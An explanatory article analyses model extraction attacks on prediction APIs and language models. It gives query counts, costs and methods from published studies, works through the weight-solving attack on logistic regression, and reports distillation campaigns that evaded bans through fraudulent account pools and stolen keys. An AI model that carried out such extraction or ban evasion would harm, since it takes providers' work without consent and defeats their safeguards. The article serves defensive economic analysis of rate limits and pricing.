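# Rate limits, query budgets and pricing as economic deterrents to model extraction

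## How a model is copied through its interface, and when the cost would deter

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model, or part of what it can do, by using its answers to queries. It concerns any company that sells access to a model while keeping the model itself secret. The company runs the model on its own servers, and customers' programs send inputs and receive outputs through an API (application programming interface), usually for a fee. Customers never see the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, but a customer who saves enough outputs can use them to train a rival model. An attacker needs "only the ability to send inputs" and receive predictions, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

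Model extraction is about as old as the sale of predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set up their own models on Amazon's and BigML's services, then copied them through the public interface. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. The quickest attack took 70 seconds and the slowest about 35 minutes, most of it spent waiting for the service to reply. The provider meters and bills each reply, so an obvious defense is to limit the number of replies or charge more for them. Whether that works depends on how much the attacker would have to pay and what the attacker would otherwise do.

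### Collecting answers and training on them

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides model extraction into three phases. Attackers write or gather inputs that draw on the abilities they want to copy, submit them to the victim model (the model under attack) and record each output, then train a student model on the pairs. In symbols, n queries to a victim M yield a dataset of pairs (x, M(x)), and training adjusts the student M′ to minimize the total discrepancy between M′(x) and M(x) over those pairs. The student seldom starts untrained. It is often a smaller model that already has general competence, and the victim's answers supply only what it lacks.

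With language models, this procedure is usually distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models to make cheaper versions for customers. Distillation becomes extraction when the copied model's owner has not agreed to it. A request and its reply form an exchange, and the most valuable exchanges include a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. From a trace, the student learns how to break a problem down as well as the answer.

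### Three goals, with very different appetites for queries

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends first on what counts as a copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two aims that earlier work had tended to conflate. Task accuracy means doing the victim model's job as well as the victim does, while fidelity means matching the victim's answers, including its mistakes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) defines both as fractions of a test set. Accuracy is the share of inputs the copy answers correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's answer.

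Suppose the victim model gets 90 of 100 test items right. A student that agrees with it on all 100 has perfect fidelity and 90 percent accuracy. If the student instead gets all 100 right, its accuracy is perfect but its fidelity is 90 percent, because it doesn't reproduce the victim's ten errors.

Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy the easiest goal for that reason. It suits a thief who wants a working product. Fidelity matters more to someone preparing a further attack, such as a spammer who wants a private replica of a spam filter to practice on. Functional equivalence, which means agreement on every possible input, can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small two-layer networks that respond only within a tiny patch of the input space, which an attacker has to search for. With 8-bit image pixels, a network twelve units wide can require on the order of 256⁴ queries,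 about 4.3 billion. That is a worst case, and fidelity on ordinary data is far easier, so a limit that rules out an exact replica may do nothing to stop a usable one.

An attacker copying a language model may have a third goal, which is to acquire one ability. Zhao and colleagues call this targeted functionality extraction. A competitor may want only the victim's skill at programming, for example, and success is then a better score on programming tests, whether or not the student resembles the victim in other ways. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories aimed at coding, using software tools and multi-step work with little supervision. The campaigns ranged from 150,000 exchanges to more than 13 million, so the cost varies widely even for this goal.

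### What limits and prices can do

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account can use in a short period. A token is the unit of text by which providers meter language models, about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes caps on both requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and the reasons it gives for them include fair access and server load. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, the caps apply to a customer's organization and projects and vary by model. They also depend on the organization's usage tier. An organization moves up through tiers named Build, Launch and Grow as its total credit purchases increase, and a separate limit governs how much it can use in a month.

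A query budget is the total number of queries an attacker needs, or that a provider allows one account over a long period. A rate limit alone can leave that total high. An account whose only cap is 60 requests a minute can still send 86,400 a day and nearly 2.6 million in 30 days. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists what bounds the attacker's budget in practice: money, quotas, rate limits, monitoring, and the attacker's skill at getting around them.

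These instruments can have three effects, and a provider should know which one it wants. Prices raise the attacker's bill. Caps slow the collection of data, which matters because models age quickly. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of one campaign, the laboratory MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A copier held to a slower pace would have ended up with a copy based more on the old model. Caps can also make the attack easier to notice, because an attacker in a hurry has to spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic found that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. This last effect helps only if the provider looks for such patterns and acts on what it finds.

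### The deterrence condition

An attacker can copy the model, get the same ability some other way, or do without. Copying is a bad bargain if it costs more than the copy is worth, and also if it costs more than the alternative route. So cost deters a rational attacker when

**n·p + A·a + S + L > min(V, B)**

On the left is the attacker's bill:

- n is the number of queries and p the price of each. For a language model, p is the average charge for an exchange, input and output tokens together.
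- A is the number of accounts and a the cost of setting up each one.
- S is the cost of training the student. The cost of finding good prompts, which Libon and colleagues treat as a separate "data budget", can go here too.
- L is the expected loss from bans and penalties: what they would cost, multiplied by how likely they are.

On the right, V is the value of the copy to the attacker and B is the cost of getting the same ability another way. The smaller of the two is the break-even point. Libon and colleagues similarly advise judging budgets against the attacker's "next-best alternative", such as training a comparable model from scratch.

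Sometimes an attacker's alternative to copying a model is to remain a paying customer. Tramèr and colleagues observed that extraction undermines a provider's business when training and extracting together cost less than the per-query charges. If the attacker would otherwise send m paid queries, then B is m·p, and a price rise increases both sides of the condition. The right side increases faster when m is larger than n, so higher prices make copying more attractive to a heavy user. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) accordingly lists daily caps and fees among the motives for stealing a model.

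Time needs a formula of its own. If q is the number of queries each account may send per day, collection takes at least

**T = n / (A·q)**

days. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber give the simplest case: an attacker with no money needs 3,000 queries from a service that gives away 1,000 a day, and so waits three days. With ten accounts the wait is about seven hours. T does not appear in the deterrence condition, but delay can reduce V, since a copy that arrives after the victim's successor is worth less.

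### A worked example

A hypothetical provider has a model that sorts clauses in legal contracts. It charges $0.02 a query and limits each account to 2,000 queries a day. A rival wants to train a student model that does the job equally well, and estimates that this will take 200,000 queries. It opens ten accounts at $30 each and expects to spend $1,500 on training. It also estimates a 25 percent chance of losing $2,000 to account bans, an expected loss of $500. The copy is worth $50,000 to the rival, which could instead pay lawyers $20,000 to label a training set.

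Neither the cost nor the time required would deter extraction in this case. Extraction costs $4,000 + $300 + $1,500 + $500 = $6,300, which is below the break-even point of $20,000, and collection takes 200,000 / (10 × 2,000) = 10 days.

Suppose the rival insists on finishing in ten days whatever the provider does, and that S and L stay as they are.

| Provider's settings | Accounts needed | Rival's bill | Deterred? |
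|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 a query, 2,000 a day, $30 an account | 10 | $6,300 | No |
| Daily cap cut to 200 | 100 | $9,000 | No |
| Daily cap cut to 200, accounts made to cost $150 | 100 | $21,000 | Yes |
| Price raised to $0.09, cap left at 2,000 | 10 | $20,300 | Yes |

As the second row shows, a tenfold cut in the cap raises the rival's bill by less than half because accounts are cheap, even though honest customers would certainly feel the cut. An attacker with a deadline of T days needs A = n / (q·T) accounts, so the first two terms of the bill become n × (p + a / (q·T)). A cap therefore acts like a surcharge of a / (q·T) on every query, which depends on both the cap and the cost of an account and is zero if accounts are free. At the original settings the surcharge is $0.0015. Cutting the cap raises it to $0.015, and making accounts costlier as well brings it to $0.075, nearly four times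 the list price.

Suppose the rival instead wants fidelity, and that this takes ten times as many queries. Lawyers labeling contracts from scratch would not reproduce this model's errors, so the cost of extraction should now be compared with V rather than B. With the original settings and ten accounts, extraction costs $42,300. That is well above $20,000, but if the replica is worth $50,000, the rival still comes out ahead, though collection now takes 100 days.

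### Which terms the provider controls

The provider nominally sets p and q, but an attacker can pay less than the list price. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes services that open accounts with stolen payment cards and use stolen API keys, so someone else pays for the queries.

A provider has only partial control over a and L. Identity checks and deposits make an account more expensive to open, but a trade in false identities lowers that cost again. A ban costs the operator only as much as replacing the account. When Anthropic shut down one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the operators, whom it linked to Alibaba, quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. A provider can also make failed attempts more expensive. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic now tightens usage limits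 on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning traces, and since September 24, 2026 it has again charged for requests that its more precise safeguards block. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that its measures together reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. Those measures include technical barriers to reading the traces, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the charges and limits.

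The attacker chooses A, and n depends mainly on the attacker's goal and skill. The provider can influence n somewhat by limiting what each answer reveals. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries against some models when the service returned labels without confidence scores. Degrading the answers is less dependable. Libon and colleagues tested a defense that distorts a model's text to make it less useful for training. At the milder settings, an attacker who deleted repetitive passages and could send twice as many queries recovered almost all of the accuracy the student model had lost.

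The provider can't control S, the cost of training the student, and it can be tiny. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), the victim, a general-purpose model for network-shaped data, took 56 hours of processor time to train, while one student took about five minutes. A student that is a sizable language model costs much more to train.

V and B depend on the attacker's circumstances. *Security Without Detection* (2025), a study of defending small networked devices by making attacks expensive, treats state attackers with near-zero marginal costs as impossible to deter this way. The same reasoning applies here to an attacker for whom accounts and computing are effectively free. B also depends on what other companies do. 许 reports that Anthropic has urged the rest of the industry to adopt defenses like its own, because distillers can otherwise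 turn to a less protected model. If an attacker would accept either model, B is the cost of copying the easier one.

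## Counting the queries that copy a classical prediction model

A classical prediction model takes an input in a fixed form, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns a class or a number. Copying one can take 41 queries or 20 million, depending on the type of model, how much each reply contains and, most of all, the data the attacker already has.

### Solving for a logistic regression

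Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant β, and converts the total t into a probability with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The owner's secret is the d weights and β, d + 1 numbers in all.

Many services return the exact probability, or confidence score, along with the predicted class. An attacker can then reverse the last step. The inverse of σ is ln(p / (1 − p)), so each reply p to an input x yields a linear equation:

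**w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + β = ln(p / (1 − p))**

The attacker needs d + 1 equations to solve for d + 1 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues point out that d + 1 equations are also enough, provided that none of the queries is redundant.

A hypothetical lender's model scores applicants on income and debt, measured in suitable units. Its secret weights are 2 for income and −1 for debt, and its constant is 0.5. An attacker can recover all three values with three queries.

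| Income | Debt | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | income weight = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | debt weight = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker can now score any applicant without paying. An income of 2 and a debt of 3 give a total of 1.5, which converts to a probability of about 82 percent, the same result the lender's model would give.

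The number of queries needed depends only on how many inputs the model takes, so it is the same whether the lender trained the model on a thousand past loans or ten million. The attacker can also choose all the queries in advance and submit them as one batch, so they may never reach a cap on requests per minute.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of their two-class datasets and extracted each model this way. The extractions took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' predictions matched the originals' on every input tested. Google's minimum fee at the time was $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, so 113 queries would have cost about six cents. To raise that to $10,000, an owner would have had to charge about $88 per prediction.

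### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Amazon's service complicated the algebra because, by default, it sorted each numerical input into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The attackers first had to find the edges of the bins by varying one input until the output changed, and this search accounts for most of the queries against a model of people's incomes. With binning switched off, copying a model that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries, one for each unknown (64 weights and a constant for each of ten classes).

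BigML's customers could charge one another for predictions from decision trees. A tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree has no equation to solve, but the confidence score often differs from leaf to leaf, so it can identify the leaf an input reached. The attackers changed one input at a time, noted where the score changed, and worked out the tests from those changes. BigML also answered queries with some inputs left blank, which let the attackers map a tree from the top down. For the largest tree they studied, with 318 leaves, leaving inputs blank reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

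| Service and model | Queries | Time | Price in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon, logistic regression, incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML, decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds | from $0.12 to $5.75 |
| BigML, decision tree, steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | from $0.40 to $20 |

Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction. The BigML prices are based on its minimum charge of $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the customer's subscription, though a model's owner could charge more.

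If a service returns only the predicted class, each reply tells the attacker merely which side of a boundary the input falls on, and the attacker has to search for the boundary. For two-class regressions the most precise method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. A cheaper method, which trained a student on inputs near the suspected boundary, reached 99 percent agreement with 827. Regressions with more than two classes took 26,000 on average and 65,000 at most, about 100 times as many as before. (Rounding the scores to four or five decimals made no difference to attacks on these, and coarser rounding only weakened them.)

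A hundredfold increase in the number of queries would be a weak defense at Amazon's price, because 65,000 queries cost $6.50. The same increase would help a provider more if its fees were already substantial.

### BigML's reply

After *Wired* covered the attacks, BigML responded with a blog post by atakancetinsoy, *Hype or Reality?*. The company called many of the results obvious, since any model open to queries is in effect a "data labeling API". It also denied that its platform was at risk, because owners could already download their own models and use them for free, and no BigML user was charging others for predictions. This rules out an immediate threat, but only as long as no one on the platform sells predictions.

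The company also said that an owner who did charge could make reconstruction prohibitively expensive by raising the price of each prediction. A higher price can deter an attacker who has a cheaper alternative, but not a customer who needs many predictions. Suppose the owner of the credit-risk tree charges $8.70 a prediction, so that the 1,150 queries needed to copy it cost about $10,000. A customer who needs 5,000 predictions would pay $43,500 for them, and could save about $33,500 by copying the tree first. At one cent a prediction, the same customer would save $38.50.

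BigML's argument about complexity was stronger. The exact attack works on single trees, and the company said it would steer anyone selling predictions toward models such as random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues hadn't tested these and suspected that attackers would get only coarse approximations. But an approximation can be good enough to sell, and later attacks on neural networks are designed only to produce approximations.

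The post also claims that BigML could easily detect and throttle the systematic search that an efficient attack on a complex classifier requires, but it gives no test results. The claim is plausible for trees, where the attack leaves long runs of queries that differ in a single input feature. It is much less plausible for a logistic regression, which an attacker can copy with one batch of random inputs, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who sends ordinary photographs or sentences.

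Perhaps the company's best argument was that selling predictions makes money in the long term only if the seller keeps improving the model. It charged for computing capacity instead, so its customers had no per-prediction fee to avoid by copying the model. This approach is little help to a provider whose product is the predictions.

### Why neural networks take more queries

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, and the effect of each weight depends on the others. Replies still give the attacker equations, but no formula solves them. The attacker has to search for weights that fit the replies, and may find a set that fits them all but gives wrong predictions on other inputs.

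Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a small network with 2,225 unknowns. With one query for every two unknowns, their copy agreed with the original on 98.2 percent of test inputs, and with five queries per unknown it agreed on 99.96 percent. Across all their networks of this size, they needed an average of 5,410 queries to pass 99.9 percent agreement. When the service returned only labels, 108,200 queries brought agreement to 99.2 percent. They doubted that extraction with that many queries would be cheaper than honest use. The queries would have cost about $11 at Amazon's rate or $54 at Google's, so a customer who needs fewer than 108,200 predictions would spend less by buying them directly.

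Image classifiers have millions of weights, so making five queries for each would be infeasible. Attackers instead train a student model on the victim's answers, and the number of queries depends on how many informative inputs they can find. Almost all possible inputs are useless, because an image of random pixels looks like static. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) estimated that a random input has a one in ten million chance of resembling the victim's training data for classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. An attacker who already has suitable photographs can skip this search.

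*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making users complete a computation before each answer. It sorts the known attacks by the data they start from. The query counts in the table below come from this paper and are based on three sets of small images. The bills assume Amazon's 2016 price, and the times assume a single account limited to 60 requests a minute.

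| Attacker's inputs | Queries | Bill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the victim's domain, best attack | under 10,000 | under $1 | under 3 hours |
| Unrelated natural photographs | 1,000 to 50,000 | up to $5 | up to 14 hours |
| A small sample of data like the victim's, plus altered versions | 10,000 to 150,000 | up to $15 | up to 42 hours |
| Synthetic images | 2 million to 20 million | $200 to $2,000 | 23 to 231 days |

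A limit of 60 requests a minute would seriously delay only the attacker who has no real images, and using ten accounts would cut even the longest wait to about three weeks. The query counts are budgets that attackers used, and they don't guarantee equally good copies.

### Thirty dollars for an image service, five hundred for text

Unrelated photographs can be enough to copy an image classifier. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) assumed an attacker who doesn't know the victim model's training data, its design or what its classes mean. The attacker sends the model photographs from some other collection and trains a student model on the probabilities it returns. Against a popular commercial image-analysis service, this produced what they call a reasonable copy for as little as $30.

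*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) lists two conditions for the attack: the service returns a probability for every class, and the student starts from a publicly available network that has already learned to recognize images. Full probabilities matter a great deal when the photographs are unrelated to the task. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports an attack by Atli and colleagues that sent 100,000 unrelated images to a victim with 94.6 percent accuracy. The student reached 88.2 percent accuracy with probabilities but only 53.6 percent with labels alone.

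Attackers have copied text models without using any coherent inputs. cleverhans' *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* (2020) notes that attackers typically have to draw their queries from data like the victim's. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) dropped that requirement in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. Google had released the language model BERT for anyone to download, and developers adapted it to particular tasks by training it further on labeled examples. The attackers also downloaded BERT, sent the victim either Wikipedia sentences or random strings of words, and trained their copy on the answers.

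Sending 67,349 queries to a model that judges whether a film review is positive cost $62.35. The original model was right 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 91.4 percent for a copy trained on its answers to Wikipedia sentences and 90.1 percent for a copy trained on its answers to gibberish. A copy trained with a tenth as many Wikipedia queries, costing about $6 at the same average rate, was right 89.6 percent of the time.

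Harder tasks cost more to copy and left a wider gap between the accuracy of the victim and the student. One victim judged whether one sentence follows from another with 85.8 percent accuracy. The best student reached 77.8 percent after 392,702 queries, which cost an estimated $387.82. Ten times as many queries would have cost nearly $4,000 and raised its accuracy only to 79.3 percent. Extra queries improve attacks like this one only slightly, so a cap set above the first few hundred thousand would change little.

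Hiding the probabilities made almost no difference here. The film-review student model lost a tenth of a percentage point, and the students on two other tasks lost less than one point each. Hiding them matters more for logistic regression because an attacker who solves equations needs exact probabilities, whereas a student that already handles language well can learn a task from labels alone.

The attack depended on BERT's prior training, so Google had in effect paid for most of the attacker's training, as it had for the victim's. Krishna and colleagues also trained a student without that prior training to answer questions about a passage. It scored 79.5 when trained on genuine questions paired with the victim's answers, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the correct wording, and 58.9 when trained on the Wikipedia queries. A student that started from BERT scored 86.1 after training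 on the same kind of queries.

### Whether the attacker saves money

A $62 bill is only meaningful when compared with the cost of building the model honestly. Shafran and colleagues divide that cost into collecting data, labeling it and training the model. They leave out computing costs, which is reasonable for small models because victim and attacker both have to train a network. The remaining cost is the number of examples multiplied by the cost of collecting and labeling each one.

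They apply this to CIFAR-10. The photographs cost almost nothing to collect because anyone can get them from the internet. Labeling all 60,000 would have cost about $2,000 with Google's labeling service or $2,400 with Amazon's, at 2024 prices. An attacker who sends 20 million synthetic images therefore saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Amazon's old fee of $0.0001 would have been just below that threshold, and Google's, at $0.0005, would have been above it.

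Their main objection is that attacks using only a few thousand queries assume the hard part of the work is already done. These attacks succeed because the attacker holds data like the victim's, and someone with such data is already close to having a model. This assumption persists in the literature. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) splits each dataset into 60 percent for the victim, 20 percent for the attacker and 20 percent for testing, so its attacker has inputs from the same source as the victim's.

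Shafran and colleagues tested how much the victim contributes in this situation. They trained three students on part of the victim's training images, labeled with the victim's full probabilities, its predicted classes, or the true classes. The students performed almost equally well, so they learned nothing from the victim beyond the images' labels. Adding unrelated inputs helped attackers who had very little relevant data, but for those who had half the training set, it improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.4 percent.

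In another experiment, they altered the victim to give consistent but misleading answers to inputs unlike its training data, which removed most of the benefit of unrelated queries. The change had less effect on some text attacks, because Wikipedia sentences and even strings of real words resemble the victim's data. Krishna's result is therefore a partial exception to the objection, because usable text inputs are free.

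Shafran and colleagues calculate that an attacker who uses the victim model to label 3,000 suitable images breaks even at $0.80 a query, compared with the $2,400 cost of labeling the full dataset. But their experiment suggests that the break-even price is lower, because the attacker could pay people $120 to label the same 3,000 images and train an equally good student model. A query is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than a human label, which is $0.04 here.

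By that test, classical services were cheap. Google's text service charged about a tenth of a cent a query, roughly a fortieth of the price of a label. At those prices the victim was the cheapest source of labels, even though the objection is right that an attacker with relevant data doesn't strictly need the victim. A provider could have removed this advantage by charging more than four cents a query, if its honest customers would have paid that.

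The advantage also disappears when the attacker needs many more queries than the victim had training examples. Krishna and colleagues attacked a model that answers yes-or-no questions, trained on 9,427 examples. With 50 times as many queries, at an estimated cost of $516, the student reached 72.7 percent accuracy, compared with the victim's 76.1 percent. Paying people four cents a label to label the original examples would have cost $377.

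Some labels can't be bought at such prices. Shafran and colleagues mention medical data, which is likely to cost more to collect and label. Credit risk is probably a stronger example, because the true label is whether a borrower repaid, and a lender learns that only by making loans and waiting. A rival that copied the $0.12 credit tree wouldn't need to spend years lending to collect those labels.

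### Which factors matter most

Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers using only the labels the classifiers returned. They tested 180 combinations of student, data, query budget and selection method. The table shows the accuracy of one type of student when copying a victim that was 93.6 percent accurate.

| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
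| The victim's own training data | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| CINIC-10, a more varied collection from the same domain | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Pictures from a public image generator | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

Data quality matters more than the number of queries. A thousand of the victim's own images produced a better student than 45,000 generated ones. Prior training also matters. A smaller student without it reached only 50.4 percent with those thousand images, though its simpler design may explain part of the gap. The student's architecture did not need to match the victim's, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend choosing a student that suits the data. They also measure a query budget against the number of examples the victim trained on rather than its number of weights. The victim in the table has about 21 million weights, and its students did well with a few tens of thousands of queries.

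The victim's accuracy limits how closely a student can copy it. The best-matched student reproduced 98.4 percent of this victim's correct answers but only 21 percent of its errors. A more accurate model has fewer errors to reproduce, so it is easier to copy closely.

Choosing queries carefully began to improve the student's accuracy reliably at about 10,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues raised accuracy at that number from 73.7 to 78.5 percent by selecting the generated images for which the student's predictions were least certain. Earlier attacks without real images had used millions of queries, so a quota designed to stop those would no longer stop every attacker who lacks real images. However, this student makes more than three times as many errors as the victim, while two earlier attacks that used 8 million queries and labels alone reached 84.5 and 87.9 percent accuracy against slightly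 better victims.

These results weaken one part of the objection in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, because a free generator can now supply relevant inputs, which makes them less scarce. They support another part, because the request that produces a picture of a frog already contains the label "frog", so the attacker may need the victim model even less.

### Queries, prices and training costs

The Amazon, Google and BigML prediction fees below date from February 2016, the image-service figure from 2018 and the text-service rates from 2019. Google didn't sell services for three of the four text tasks, so Krishna and colleagues estimated those bills from its charges for similar services. For the CIFAR-10 attacks and the small neural networks, the bill is the query count multiplied by Amazon's 2016 fee. The last column covers only labels. Its figures for text assume that each example in the victim's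 training set cost four cents to label, the price of an image label, which is probably too low for tasks that require reading a passage.

| Model | Queries | Price then | Cost of the victim's labels | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes, exact scores | 41 on average | about $0.02 (Google) | – | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Logistic regression on Amazon, incomes | 1,485 | $0.15 | – | Tramèr and colleagues |
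| Decision tree on BigML, credit risk | 1,150 | from $0.12 to $5.75 | – | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Small neural network, exact scores | 5,410 on average | $0.54 | – | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Small neural network, labels only | 108,200 on average | $10.82 | – | Tramèr and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, images from its domain | under 10,000 | under $1 | $2,000 to $2,400 | Dziedzic and colleagues |
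| CIFAR-10 classifier, synthetic images | 20 million | $2,000 | $2,000 to $2,400 | Dziedzic and colleagues |
| Commercial image-analysis service | – | from $30 | – | Orekondy and colleagues |
| BERT, film reviews | 67,349 | $62.35 | about $2,700 | Krishna and colleagues |
| BERT, questions about a passage | 87,599 | $115.01 | about $3,500 | Krishna and colleagues |
| BERT, whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $387.82 | about $15,700 | Krishna and colleagues |
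| BERT, yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | $516.05 | about $380 | Krishna and colleagues |

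## What it costs to copy a language model's abilities

Published estimates of the cost of copying a language model's abilities range from $8 in fees for one narrow skill to more than four billion tokens for reasoning in several fields. Some estimates count requests, while others count examples, which are the pairs of request and answer used to train the student model. An attacker may pay for dozens of answers for each one that becomes an example.

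### One narrow task

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) copied one skill of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering questions about a passage. They sent it about 100,000 questions from SQuAD, a public collection of questions, each paired with a passage that contains the answer. The requests took 48 hours and cost $50. One in six failed or produced an unusable reply, which left 83,335 answers. The researchers used most of these to train RoBERTa-Large, a freely available relative of BERT. The trained model gave exactly the right answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack averaged about 35 requests a minute, so a limit of 60 a minute wouldn't have slowed it.

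Birch and colleagues estimate that human labels for the same questions would have cost $3,600. But SQuAD already includes human answers, and students trained on those did about as well, so copying saves money only on a task with no public answers. Paying for GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers did produce closer copies, which agreed with it up to 10 percent more often than the students trained on human answers did. The attackers then found misleading passages that fooled their best copy and sent these to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which raised the success rate of that attack by 11 percent.

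Other narrow skills have cost similar amounts. *StepGap* (2026) describes a program that checks a chain of reasoning for steps that lack evidence. Its developers distilled this skill from a larger model, the teacher, into a student with 7 billion parameters. They paid $8 in fees and used one H100, an AI processor, for two hours. The student kept 87 percent of the teacher's F1 score, which penalizes both missed gaps and false alarms. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) covers embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that search engines can compare meanings. It puts the fees for copying such a model at about $88 for one from OpenAI and $68 for one from Cohere.

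Spending more doesn't necessarily make a copy much better. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024) reports that models trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs learned domain-specific tasks from a few examples and improved only slightly after that. They did poorly on tasks requiring extra knowledge, such as translation.

### A convincing assistant for under $600

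A more ambitious copier wants a general assistant that follows whatever instruction a user types. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to expand these to 52,000 for less than $500. Training LLaMA 7B, a model Meta had released for research, on these examples took three hours with eight processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the resulting model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

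The judges were five of the authors. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test might be too small and too uniform, and they found that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it named Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974, as the capital of Tanzania.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained several student models on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens, to test how much ability the students acquired. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge and programming, students trained on broad conversations did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse.

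The student models had copied ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA used a list 13 percent of the time, and a student trained on 150 million tokens used one 81 percent of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts again, it used a list 83 percent of the time. Training also made nearly all the students' answers sound authoritative, whether or not they were right.

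Narrow training worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten sample questions about facts in Wikipedia and had it generate 6,000 similar ones with answers. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, which tests knowledge of such facts. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None from ChatGPT | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |

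With the 6,000 questions, the larger student closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues argue that to match ChatGPT in all areas, a copier starting from a model like LLaMA would need a dataset much closer in size to that model's original training data.

This finding means that a cheap copy is worth less (V in the deterrence condition is lower), though it is no more expensive to make. V falls less if the copier's customers judge answers as the crowd workers did. Gudibande and colleagues also paid no fees for the broad conversations, which they collected from websites and chat servers where ChatGPT users had posted them. API prices and caps don't affect answers that users have already published.

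### Reasoning from 1,000 traces, or 800,000

Copying a model's ability to reason can look just as cheap. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a freely available model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Qwen's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems for strong high school students, rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, compared with Gemini's 60 percent. Making the trained model reason for longer before it answered raised its score to 56.7 percent, with no further queries to Gemini.

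But Muennighoff and colleagues sent the teacher many more questions, 59,029 in all, and then looked for the best 1,000 answers. They removed failed requests and badly formatted items, as well as questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. Then they drew questions across 50 fields from the remaining 24,496, favoring those with long reasoning traces. They don't report the fees.

An attacker could spend less by removing the questions Qwen can solve before paying the teacher for any answers. That check removed about half of the usable pool. Muennighoff and colleagues have also published their dataset, so another attacker can send just the 1,000 selected questions to a different model.

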